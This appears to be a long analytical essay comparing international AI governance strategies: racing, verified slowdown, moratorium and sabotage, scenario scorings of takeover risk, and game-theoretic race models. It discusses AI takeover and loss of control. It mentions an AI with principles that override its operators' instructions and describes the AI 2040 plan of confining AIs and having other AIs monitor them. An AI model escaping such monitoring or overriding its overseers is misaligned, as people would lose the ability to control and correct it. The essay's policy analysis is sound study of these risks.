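This argument overlooks that a state could reasonably race now against a rival that it expects to race later. Aschenbrenner believes that China has not yet recognised the importance of AGI but will. However, a crash programme might itself prompt the rival to race, and *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essays, argues that even his account of the danger helps to bring it about. The reply draws on work by Nathan Sears, who blamed the failure to eliminate existential threats in the twentieth century on governments' habit of treating them as problems of national defence.

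Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The risk depends on what a country believes about its rival's AI, so the two countries could fight over a decisive advantage that does not exist.

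Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is both more likely and worse if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. An AI that can defeat every army can also defeat its owner's. Such an advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capabilities, after which methods of control that worked on a weaker system may fail. Competition also moves money and researchers from control to capabilities.

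Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be very dangerous, which is why he wants a large lead. The disagreement is over whether anyone can get a comfortable lead and whether the leader would use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would, noting that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for alignment. A lead doesn't improve safety if the leader never slows down. Even a leader that does slow down may misjudge how much time it has. If a rival has secretly stolen its models, it could spend six months on safety when it has only two to spare.

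The remaining danger is that the United States wins the race but becomes a dictatorship, losing the democracy it was defending. A superintelligence that could overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and Katzke and Futerman think it would make a coup far more likely. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI could do so only if it had principles that override its operators' instructions. Working these out takes time and public debate, which a secret crash programme does not allow.

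This is a strong argument against a secret national project, but it does not settle the case for cooperation, because a joint international project would also concentrate power. A joint project could divide control among governments that distrust each other, which should make a coup harder, but those governments might also agree to shut everyone else out.

If superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, all three dangers would shrink, but the reward for racing would shrink too. The race would then be ordinary technological competition, which Katzke and Futerman do not object to. Loss of control could still do enormous harm, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to defeat every army.

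### Acting alone on everyone's behalf

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act is harmful. A laboratory that plans to shut down its competitors by force looks like a threat to them and to governments, so they have reason to trust it less and race harder. He also rejected the assumption that nobody else would help. A developer with very powerful AI could use it to demonstrate the danger, and governments could then impose limits with a legitimacy that no laboratory has.

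Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on governments failing to act even after a clear warning. Critch's alternative leaves the world unprotected from the next careless developer if governments would fail, but a pivotal act destroys the chance of an agreement and may start a war if they would act. Yudkowsky's case also depends on the actor controlling its AI well enough to perform the act safely. If the actor is wrong about having that control, the act itself causes a catastrophe.

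The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them makes this kind of mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. It can arise even when nobody is reckless, because the most optimistic person's judgment determines whether anyone acts. If five well-meaning actors could each take a step that would harm everyone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one acts is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With twenty actors, it is 88%.

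One remedy is for each actor to treat the others' restraint as evidence that its own judgment may be mistaken. Another is to decide together. If three of the five had to agree before anyone could act, the chance of the harmful step would fall below 1%. Requiring all five to agree would lower it further, but would also let any one of them block a beneficial step. If each actor had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting such a step, unanimity would block it 41% of the time.

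These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If all five rely on the same mistaken theory of alignment, they will tend to be wrong together. If they always made the same errors, the chance that someone acts would fall to 10%, but a vote would offer no protection. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so their mistakes are probably somewhat linked.

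The curse is a reason to avoid only some unilateral actions. Rendall and colleagues point out that if one state learns how to align AI and shares the method, other states will probably adopt it, since none wants its rivals to lose control. Having more states work independently makes such a discovery more likely, just as it makes a dangerous step more likely. If five states each had an independent 10% chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one would find it is 41%.

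### Not knowing who will win

Eric Drexler argues in AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that states should expect to remain uncertain about who is ahead. New algorithms upset forecasts based on computing power, and systems that do well in tests can fail in combat. A government also can't know what its rivals have stolen. In 2023 American officials discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical US infrastructure for years.

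No state can therefore be justifiably confident of winning, and Drexler thinks that becoming confident would be dangerous. Once it was clear who would win, the losing side might take extreme measures. For instance, it could explode a nuclear weapon high above its enemy's coast, destroying electronics for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone, and gamble that the enemy would not respond by bombing cities. Drexler concludes that states are safer if they leave it unclear who would win, develop defensive technology and find ways to verify each other's capabilities without exposing every secret.

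Uncertainty deters governments only if they know how uncertain they are. Rendall and colleagues warn that when the balance of power is hard to measure, both sides may go to war, each believing it is likely to win. Drexler also accepts that one side could eventually pull so far ahead that its advantage became obvious. Uncertainty would then no longer deter the leader, although any cooperation the two sides had already built might still limit the damage.

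Drexler's view conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States offers a deal once China can see that it has lost. China would still have nuclear weapons then, but would expect to lose their protection soon. Aschenbrenner wants the deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. But China would have to trust a promise of noninterference that the United States would soon be strong enough to break.

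Forethought argues for bargaining earlier, while neither side knows who will win, just as people have to buy insurance before a fire. The argument holds only if states are risk-averse, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the one before.

In a simple example, two states race for a prize of 100 that the winner takes whole, and each values any amount at its square root. With even odds, racing is worth half the square root of 100, which is 5. A guaranteed half of the prize is worth the square root of 50, or about 7.1, so both states prefer to share. A state with a 90% chance of winning values the race at 9, the same as a guaranteed 81, so it would still accept a deal that gave it 81 or more. Its rival values a 10% chance the same as a guaranteed 1, so any split that gives the favourite between 81 and 99 leaves neither worse off. The closer the favourite is to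 certain victory, the less it can gain from a deal.

If states value resources in direct proportion to their amount, the gain disappears, because a sure 50 is worth as much as an even chance of 100. A deal also becomes harder if the states disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 90% chance, each demands at least 81, and there is only 100 to divide. Two equally confident states can agree only if each puts its own chance at about 71% or lower.

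Forethought's own example uses a steeper form of risk aversion and gives the winner 10,000 units and the loser 1. At even odds, each side would settle for a guaranteed 100 units, which leaves 9,800 units of mutual gain to divide. At 90% odds the gain is 6,016, and at 99% it is 879. The expected gain shrinks as time passes, even if one side is already ahead, because a move towards certainty reduces the gain more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. If the leading side is tempted to wait for better terms, its rival can offer it a larger share to sign now, and both can still come out ahead.

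Enforcing the deal is harder than agreeing to it. As soon as one side is confident it could take everything, it has a strong reason to break its promise. An agreement would have to stop either side from reaching that position, perhaps by having them grow at the same pace. Forethought calls deals between great powers both the most promising kind of early agreement and the least tractable.

### Losing the sprint

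A state that refuses to race for advanced AI, or races and loses, may not stay behind. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) separates the sprint to develop advanced AI from the marathon of benefiting from it. He expects frequent accidents because people will connect unpredictable AI agents to infrastructure that is already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. Success in the marathon depends on how far the benefits exceed the damage. A runner-up that handles accidents better, learns from the winner's mistakes and has no development debts to repay could eventually overtake the winner.

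Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower, but he gives no scale for those costs. With so small an advantage, resilience overturns a lead soon only if accidents cancel out most of AI's benefits, as some invented figures show. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 90. The winner gains 10 a year, while the runner-up, with costs of 85.5, gains 14.5. If the runner-up starts two years late, its total gains match the winner's about six and a half years after the winner began. If the winner's costs are only 10, the winner gains 90 a year and the runner-up 90.5, and catching up takes 362 years.

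Jackson confines his argument to futures between radical abundance and human extinction, and he assumes that the runner-up eventually gets the technology. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent that and end the competition. Still, a state can invest in resilience without a rival's consent and without threatening anyone, so resilience is a sensible hedge under either strategy.

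### Keeping options open

Being able to change course can be worth more than the apparent advantage of acting at once. Suppose a state thinks alignment is 70% likely to be easy. On an invented scale, building superintelligence is worth 100 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard, and never building it is worth 40. Building now has an expected value of 70. The state could instead wait until it learns whether alignment is easy, which lowers the value of either outcome by 10. It would then build if alignment is easy, for a value of 90, and never build if it is hard, for a value of 30. The expected value of waiting is 72, slightly better than building now, even though building now looked far better than never building.

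A rival can reverse this result. If there is a 20% chance that the rival will win during the delay, leaving the state with a payoff of only 10, waiting is worth 59.6 and the state should build now. Supporters of unilateral and cooperative strategies can therefore both claim to keep options open, because a lead lets one state wait without being overtaken and an agreement makes the rival wait as well. Under either strategy, waiting helps only if researchers learn something during the delay, and people who think researchers learn mainly from more capable systems would dispute that they will.

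The two strategies differ in how easily they can be reversed. Under a unilateral strategy, the leader can stop at any time before it builds a superintelligence, but may be unable to correct a mistake afterwards. Under a cooperative strategy, states that have agreed to hold back can resume development if the agreement proves unnecessary, provided they have kept their chips and researchers. But keeping them also lets a state that cheats move faster. Destroying the chips would slow a cheating state, but would also make the agreement harder to reverse.

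Some early steps avoid most of this conflict. Drexler suggests joint work on verification, safety standards and defensive technology, which states can begin without giving up their current positions. He calls these "zero-regret options", but that is somewhat overstated because inspections can expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this risk, but expect states to accept some exposure when the alternative is so dangerous.

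Larger agreements are harder to keep flexible. Uncertainty makes an early deal attractive, but it also means leaders must sign before they understand what they are giving away. Forethought suggests limiting a first agreement to the resources states could use within about twenty years and negotiating the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after thirty years, when its members would know more about what the continent was worth. A fixed date has a serious drawback with AI, because each side may race to become the stronger party before talks resume.

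## Strategies compared scenario by scenario

Whether a government should wait, bargain or press ahead depends on which future it faces. Several groups have therefore listed possible futures and judged how well each strategy would do in them. Most of their scores are informed opinion, so the reasons behind a score matter more than the score.

### The 2024 map

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) makes the broadest of these comparisons. Barnett and Scher name it among the work closest to their own. It deals with transformative AI, meaning systems that could replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

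The comparison covers three strategies. In Cooperative Development, governments regulate AI nationally and internationally while several trustworthy developers build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered viruses, before dangerous AI spreads. In Strategic Advantage, the United States or an alliance takes control of its AI companies and races to a dominant position. In a Global Moratorium, states stop AI development above a certain level of capability, mainly by controlling chips and large training runs.

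Martin and colleagues ask which strategy is best for each combination of alignment difficulty and timelines. They rate difficulty from 1 to 10. Today's training methods would be enough at levels 1 to 3, and experimental methods would work at levels 4 to 7. From level 8 upwards, alignment would require fundamentally new approaches or be impossible. This table simplifies their results.

| | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
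|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (1–3)** | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if timelines are extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| **Moderate (4–7)** | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage at levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
| **Very hard (8–10)** | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

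Cooperative Development benefits from long timelines because regulation and defensive technology take years to mature. If advanced AI is more than twenty years away, it is the best strategy at every level of alignment difficulty, since researchers might find a safer way to build AI in that time. If alignment is very hard and time is short, it makes no difference who builds the AI, so the best plan is to stop everyone from building it.

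Martin and colleagues also favor a moratorium when transformative AI is only a year or two away, even if alignment is easy, because society could not adapt fast enough to prevent misuse. But they say that states would need time to agree on a moratorium and set up enforcement, so they favor the plan that is hardest to arrange in the scenario that leaves the least time to do so.

The paper is not entirely consistent about when Strategic Advantage is best. Its summary favours the strategy when alignment is easy and timelines are under five years, but according to its description of the map, the strategy gains ground "as alignment gets harder". These claims can mostly be reconciled. Compared with a moratorium, Strategic Advantage looks better the easier alignment is, because the winner of the race can control what it builds. Compared with Cooperative Development, it looks better when alignment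 is somewhat harder, because one national project can do more safety research than regulators could impose on many companies. On that reading, Strategic Advantage should do best when alignment is moderately difficult.

The case for racing when alignment is easy is instead that AI that arrives quickly is easier to misuse, and that a dominant state could contain the damage. Martin and colleagues use the same danger to argue for a moratorium when timelines are extremely short. They give 2027 as an example of "extremely short" but set no boundary, so someone who expects easily aligned AI in three years cannot tell whether the map supports racing or a moratorium. They also count difficulty level 4 as easy in one passage and moderate in another.

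Martin and colleagues acknowledge wider limits to the map. They treat all three strategies as feasible, although they think Cooperative Development would be the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest. They also assume the reader starts out indifferent between the three, which they admit is unrealistic. Someone who expects a race to cause a war should still oppose racing, though less strongly in some futures than in others.

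Feasibility alone can change which strategy is best to pursue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in some future a moratorium would be worth 80, Strategic Advantage 40 and Cooperative Development 30, and that a failed campaign for any of them leaves the world at 20. The moratorium would rank first on the map. But if the campaigns have a 10%, 50% and 70% chance of success respectively, their expected values are 26, 30 and 27, and the moratorium becomes the worst of the three to campaign for. Martin and colleagues think a failed moratorium could even be worse than no attempt, because it might slow only the most careful developers.

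### Switching between strategies

Martin and colleagues suggest Cooperative Development as the default under uncertainty, partly because it is the easiest strategy to leave. Governments could tighten their rules into a moratorium, or nationalise AI companies and start to race. A state that began by racing would find it much harder to switch to cooperation, because its rivals would distrust it and would be racing too.

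If chips keep improving during a moratorium on frontier research, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends by running new algorithms on much better hardware. Researchers call this risk a hardware overhang. Martin and colleagues think states could still move from a moratorium to Cooperative Development, but that moving to Strategic Advantage seems infeasible.

This asymmetry is plausible, but it concerns how easily a state can begin a new strategy, not whether that strategy will succeed. A state that cooperates for five years and then decides to race may find that its rival has caught up. Martin and colleagues accept that if China did not cooperate in good faith, the attempt would probably erode the West's lead. Cooperation therefore keeps the option of racing open only if the state can detect cheating by its rival early.

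Countries in a race may also still be able to switch to cooperation. Martin and colleagues themselves cite the arms control treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed during their arms race. Aschenbrenner's offer of a deal to China would be this kind of switch. But the Cold War treaties left both sides able to retaliate, and a decisive lead in superintelligence would not.

### MIRI's four scenarios

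Barnett and Scher, writing for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, rate four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, states build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to control AI worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies developing AI under little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, states slow each other down by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

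| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that the world becomes stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

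Barnett and Scher consider only the first scenario acceptable. They object that the US National Project would have to do seven difficult things: stay ahead, keep its AI from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any technical limits, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home. Even with an independent 90% chance at each, it would have only a 48% chance of succeeding at all seven.

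They do not think Light-Touch can last, because governments will step in once AI matters to their armies and economies. Until then, companies would probably release very capable models openly, and terrorists could use these to make biological weapons, which are easier to build than to defend against. Threat of Sabotage is stable only while states can see and disrupt each other's projects. They probably can as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that requirement could change.

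A halt would also require states to agree on the danger, find the chips, enforce the rules (perhaps for decades), and recognise when it was safe to resume. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its disadvantages, but they rate a halt that governments have already achieved and include no column for the chance of achieving one.

The preference for a halt rests on more than pessimism about alignment. If someone who thought alignment was easy changed every rating for loss of control to low, the halt would still have the lowest risk of war, and no other scenario would have a lower risk of lock-in. An off switch would also help against terrorism, so a government could want one even if it never expected to order a full halt.

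### Plans for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt, by contrast, asks what people should do given the political will that exists, and his plans get worse as political will decreases. Below Plan D he adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody is working on the problem and the priority is to create more political will. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

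His plans are more like instructions for people in different positions than like rival strategies. An engineer at an AI company cannot choose ten years of international cooperation, but can prepare for the point in Plan C where the leading company hands safety work over to AIs it hopes it can trust. A diplomat can work towards Plan A at the same time. Neither of them can learn from a ranking of outcomes where their effort would do the most good.

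### A plan told as a story

*AI 2040* tests its Plan A by telling a year-by-year story in which the plan works. Its six authors chose this form because they believe most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026). They recommend Plan A but do not predict that it will happen.

In the story, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. China also fears mass unemployment and uncontrollable AI, and it worries about what the United States would do with superintelligence. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), adds that an enforced tie would benefit China because it is behind.

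During the first year, large owners of AI chips declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. All new training runs stop in the meantime, though companies can still use existing models. Most other countries then join.

This is fast, but it may be possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose hardware in data centres and check its records at a facility that both sides trust.

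When research resumes in 2030, developers must make almost all of it public, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties in a model. Regulators slow progress whenever they are not confident it is safe. They also steer developers towards improving AI with more computing power rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once others know it.

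These terms delay superintelligence by about ten years. In the scenario where the United States races, AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence follows about a year later. (The AI Futures Project's announcement gives 2030 as the date.) Under Plan A, AI matches top human experts in 2035, and then all sides pause. Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

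During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs do alignment research inside guarded data centres. Alexander explains that the plan relies on confining these AIs and having other AIs watch them, rather than assuming they are trustworthy. These safeguards would not work on a superintelligence. Regulators let development continue towards superintelligence only around 2040, once researchers have learned how to align AI.

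### What happens if the deal breaks down

The plan is meant to ensure that a country which abandons the deal loses its computing power. Hamamoto describes the mechanism, called "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country's data centres are exposed to the other's military. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips to prevent their capture. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

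A country could also cheat in secret. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The team calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the other 1.5% and used them to develop dangerous AI. Plan A takes about eleven years from the deal to superintelligence, so there is little room for delay.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan could make a breakdown more dangerous. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten thousandfold by 2040, while the deal holds back software. If the deal then failed, an intelligence explosion could go much faster than it would today. Martin and colleagues had the same worry about hardware overhang at the end of a moratorium.

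The threat of mutual destruction only partly answers this objection. Computing power grows so much that the data centres built abroad could soon hold most of it, and a country that left the deal would lose its share. But the threat would not stop two governments from agreeing to lift the limits too early. The team's later summary for policymakers recommends self-destruct switches on data centres, which would help only if someone was willing to use them. Governments could instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, but then a secret project could use the better algorithms.

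### The plans it rejects

*AI 2040* also describes what the United States might do instead. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI projects and uses the extra time for safety. In Plan C, the leading company uses part of its lead for safety, and in a variant called C+, domestic regulation provides somewhat more time. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, and Plan S is an indefinite halt. The plan letters do not match Greenblatt's exactly, although he is one of the six authors.

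Hamamoto reproduces fellow author Eli Lifland's estimates of how well each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| | Avoids AI takeover | Leads to a great future | Chance of happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A: verified slowdown** | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| **Plan B: sabotage** | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
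| **Plan C+: domestic regulation** | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| **Plan C: use the lead** | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| **Plan D: race** | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D, but not in the exact figures. The team's main fear about Plan B is war. They also worry that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

Plan S is the closest competitor to Plan A, and the team thinks it might be better. They reject it because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade. The race would then start again, and alignment researchers would have made less progress than under Plan A because they would have had only today's AI to study. Barnett and Scher think the necessary research might take decades, so they would presumably see a ten-year limit as a reason to strengthen the halt. The choice between the two plans depends on how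 long an agreement can last and how hard alignment is.

The team has changed its view of where to start since publishing the scenario, suggesting in August 2026 that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then seek an international agreement. For example, it could require them to spend 25% of their computing power on safety work, or let them automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The team argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less advanced American models to copy. Unlike racing, this unilateral step doesn't make a later agreement harder to reach.

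### Criticisms, and the possibility of a stall

Many critics doubt that the governments would agree. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the most common objections, beginning with the claims that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either. Other objections are that the plan is too fast, too slow, unnecessary or authoritarian. The story assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, so it can't show that America would agree. It is meant to portray other countries realistically, and it tries to show why China might agree.

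A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that politicians would not adopt the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and thought that an American government that did adopt it would take over the AI companies. The team considered something close to this in Plan B, where the president controls a merged national project, but in Plan A the companies remain private.

Alexander worries most that the deal would not last long enough. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Like Rendall and colleagues, he expects that developers will eventually need so little hardware that inspectors could not find it all.

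The economic forecasts are the easiest part to attack. In the story, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, seriously doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth, and notes that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. If growth were much slower, the verification system could still work, but the enormous payments to citizens that help make the plan politically attractive would be unaffordable.

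AI progress might also stall. A limit on capabilities does little harm if nobody can reach it, but countries would still have to accept inspections, a year without new training runs and data centres within reach of a rival's army. Political support would probably fade if the danger did not appear. If progress then resumed, the unused chips would make it faster. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "I'm wrong about everything".

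Some of the early steps would still be worth taking. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research. They include better information and more expertise for governments, and research on verification. The *AI 2040* team recommends many of the same measures for the near term. A government unsure whether AI will stall could therefore begin on Plan A without committing to the treaty.

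### The map with 2026 forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 fall in all three columns of the 2024 map. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that there was about a 50% chance AI would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. That points to the column for timelines under five years. Metaculus users' median forecast of 2033 for AGI belongs in the middle column. The median expert forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, which is 2050 if AGI arrives this century, belongs in the last. These forecasts use different definitions, so the placement is only approximate.

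Someone who trusts the institute's experts on timelines should choose Cooperative Development however hard alignment is. With the Metaculus date, the best choice is Cooperative Development if alignment is easy and a moratorium if it is very hard, but it is less certain in between. Kokotajlo's date rules out Cooperative Development and leaves a choice between racing and stopping. People who agree about alignment can therefore still want opposite policies because their timelines differ.

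Medians also don't show how uncertain each group is. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of a date one column earlier than their median, as did the institute's experts, again assuming AGI arrives this century. A planner who accepts either forecast has to prepare for more than one column, so being able to switch strategies easily matters more than having the best strategy for any single column.

The map also treats timelines as fixed, although the strategies change them. In *AI 2040*, the agreement moves superintelligence from about four years away to about fourteen, which shifts it from the map's first column to the second. A race could bring it closer. Plan A does not fit any of the three strategies, because it starts as a moratorium on training and becomes a form of joint development. With short timelines, Martin and colleagues' map leaves only racing or stopping, partly because their list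 did not include a moratorium followed by joint development.

### What the scores can and cannot settle

The people who score these strategies also define them, choose the futures and decide how well each government behaves. *AI 2040* gives its preferred plan a wise American president and a detailed story, while Plans C and D get short chapters that refer readers to the team's earlier scenario for the ending. Detail helps expose gaps in a plan, but it can also make the plan seem more likely than it is, because each added event makes the story easier to imagine while making it less probable.

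Written scores let readers check what an argument depends on. On Lifland's figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points, while moving to Plan C raises it by 15. A campaign for Plan C would have to shift about three times as much probability away from Plan D to do as much good as a campaign for Plan A. That is possible, because Plan C is much less ambitious.

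Greenblatt's figures make the comparison much closer. Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 55% under Plan D and about 80% under Plan C, and that none of the authors puts it above 81% under Plan A. By this measure, Plan A would be barely better than Plan C. The estimates come from separate documents and may rest on different assumptions. A takeover is also not the only danger. But if the estimates are roughly comparable, two people who worked on the same scenario disagree about whether an international agreement would add much to what one careful company could do with a small lead.

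## One-shot models of an AI race

A government may agree that a verified slowdown would be best and still refuse to slow down, because the outcome also depends on its rival's choice. Game theorists often study this problem with one-shot models, in which each side chooses once without seeing the other's choice. The theorists look for stable outcomes, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

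The models differ on whether the size of a possible catastrophe affects a state's decision to race. In some, a state holds back if it thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough. In another, states race even if everyone could die.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Many later models build on it. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

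A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins safely, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues consider this close to the real situation, because AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the task is. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε × *se*/μ. However, the wins it would have had anyway become riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

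*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. A higher μ makes the race safer because natural differences in capability matter more, and a team gains less by reducing safety.

The formulas for all three levels of knowledge give these risks of disaster:

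| | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, full enmity, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, full enmity, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, full enmity, μ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, half enmity, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team knows every capability, the leader lowers its safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by going lower. The leader can therefore stay quite safe if it is far ahead, but gives up almost all safety if the race is close.

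Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. At half enmity and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects. A merger also reduces the number of teams. This supports a joint international project, and gives some support to a national or allied project, which would merge competing companies. But an allied project would not reduce enmity towards the states it left out, and could easily increase it.

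### When information about a rival helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their two states also trade safety for performance, but a state with a lead of *d* in performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10, and 99% if *m* is 50. Decisiveness is low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when the new technology refines an existing one. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety buys a large increase in the chance of winning.

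If states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or discover that they are close and drastically cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races, where a small lead almost guarantees victory. In other races, the risk is lower when both capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues' warning that information can raise the risk therefore applies mainly to highly decisive races.

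The race for the atomic bomb shows that ignorance of a rival's progress can also do harm. The United States pressed ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

It is unclear how decisive an AI race would be. If developers can reach superintelligence by scaling up current systems, the side with more computing power will probably win, and publishing each side's capabilities could make a close race worse. Publishing them is more likely to help if superintelligence requires new ideas.

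None of this is an argument against verification, because the states in these models cannot observe what a treaty inspector would check. They may learn how capable a rival is, but they never see how much safety it has chosen, so they cannot make their own restraint depend on that choice. Inspectors would probably also learn something about capabilities, which could be a problem if the two sides turned out to be nearly level.

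Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's safety affects the risk of disaster, as it would if both states eventually used the technology. The more the loser's safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes. Caution still sets a state back in the race just as much, but its protection now depends partly on the other state's caution, so each is tempted to leave safety to its rival.

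### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

The forum post *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises an argument that advocates of racing often make as "if we don't build it, then they will". This argument describes a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that game and change one payoff at a time. Each row of the table shows what a state receives in the four possible situations.

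| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **After doubting that the winner would dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After counting the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change makes a mutual race worse, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma because a state still prefers a mutual race to being the only one that holds back. After the second change, a state whose rival holds back gets the same payoff from racing as from holding back. Only the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, creates a trust dilemma.

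The stated reason for the last change is that cooperation limits the dangers of AI and may make war less likely. But those benefits come from a working agreement with some way to check on the other side, which is harder to reach than a decision not to race. The table includes the benefits of verification but doesn't account for whether states can set it up.

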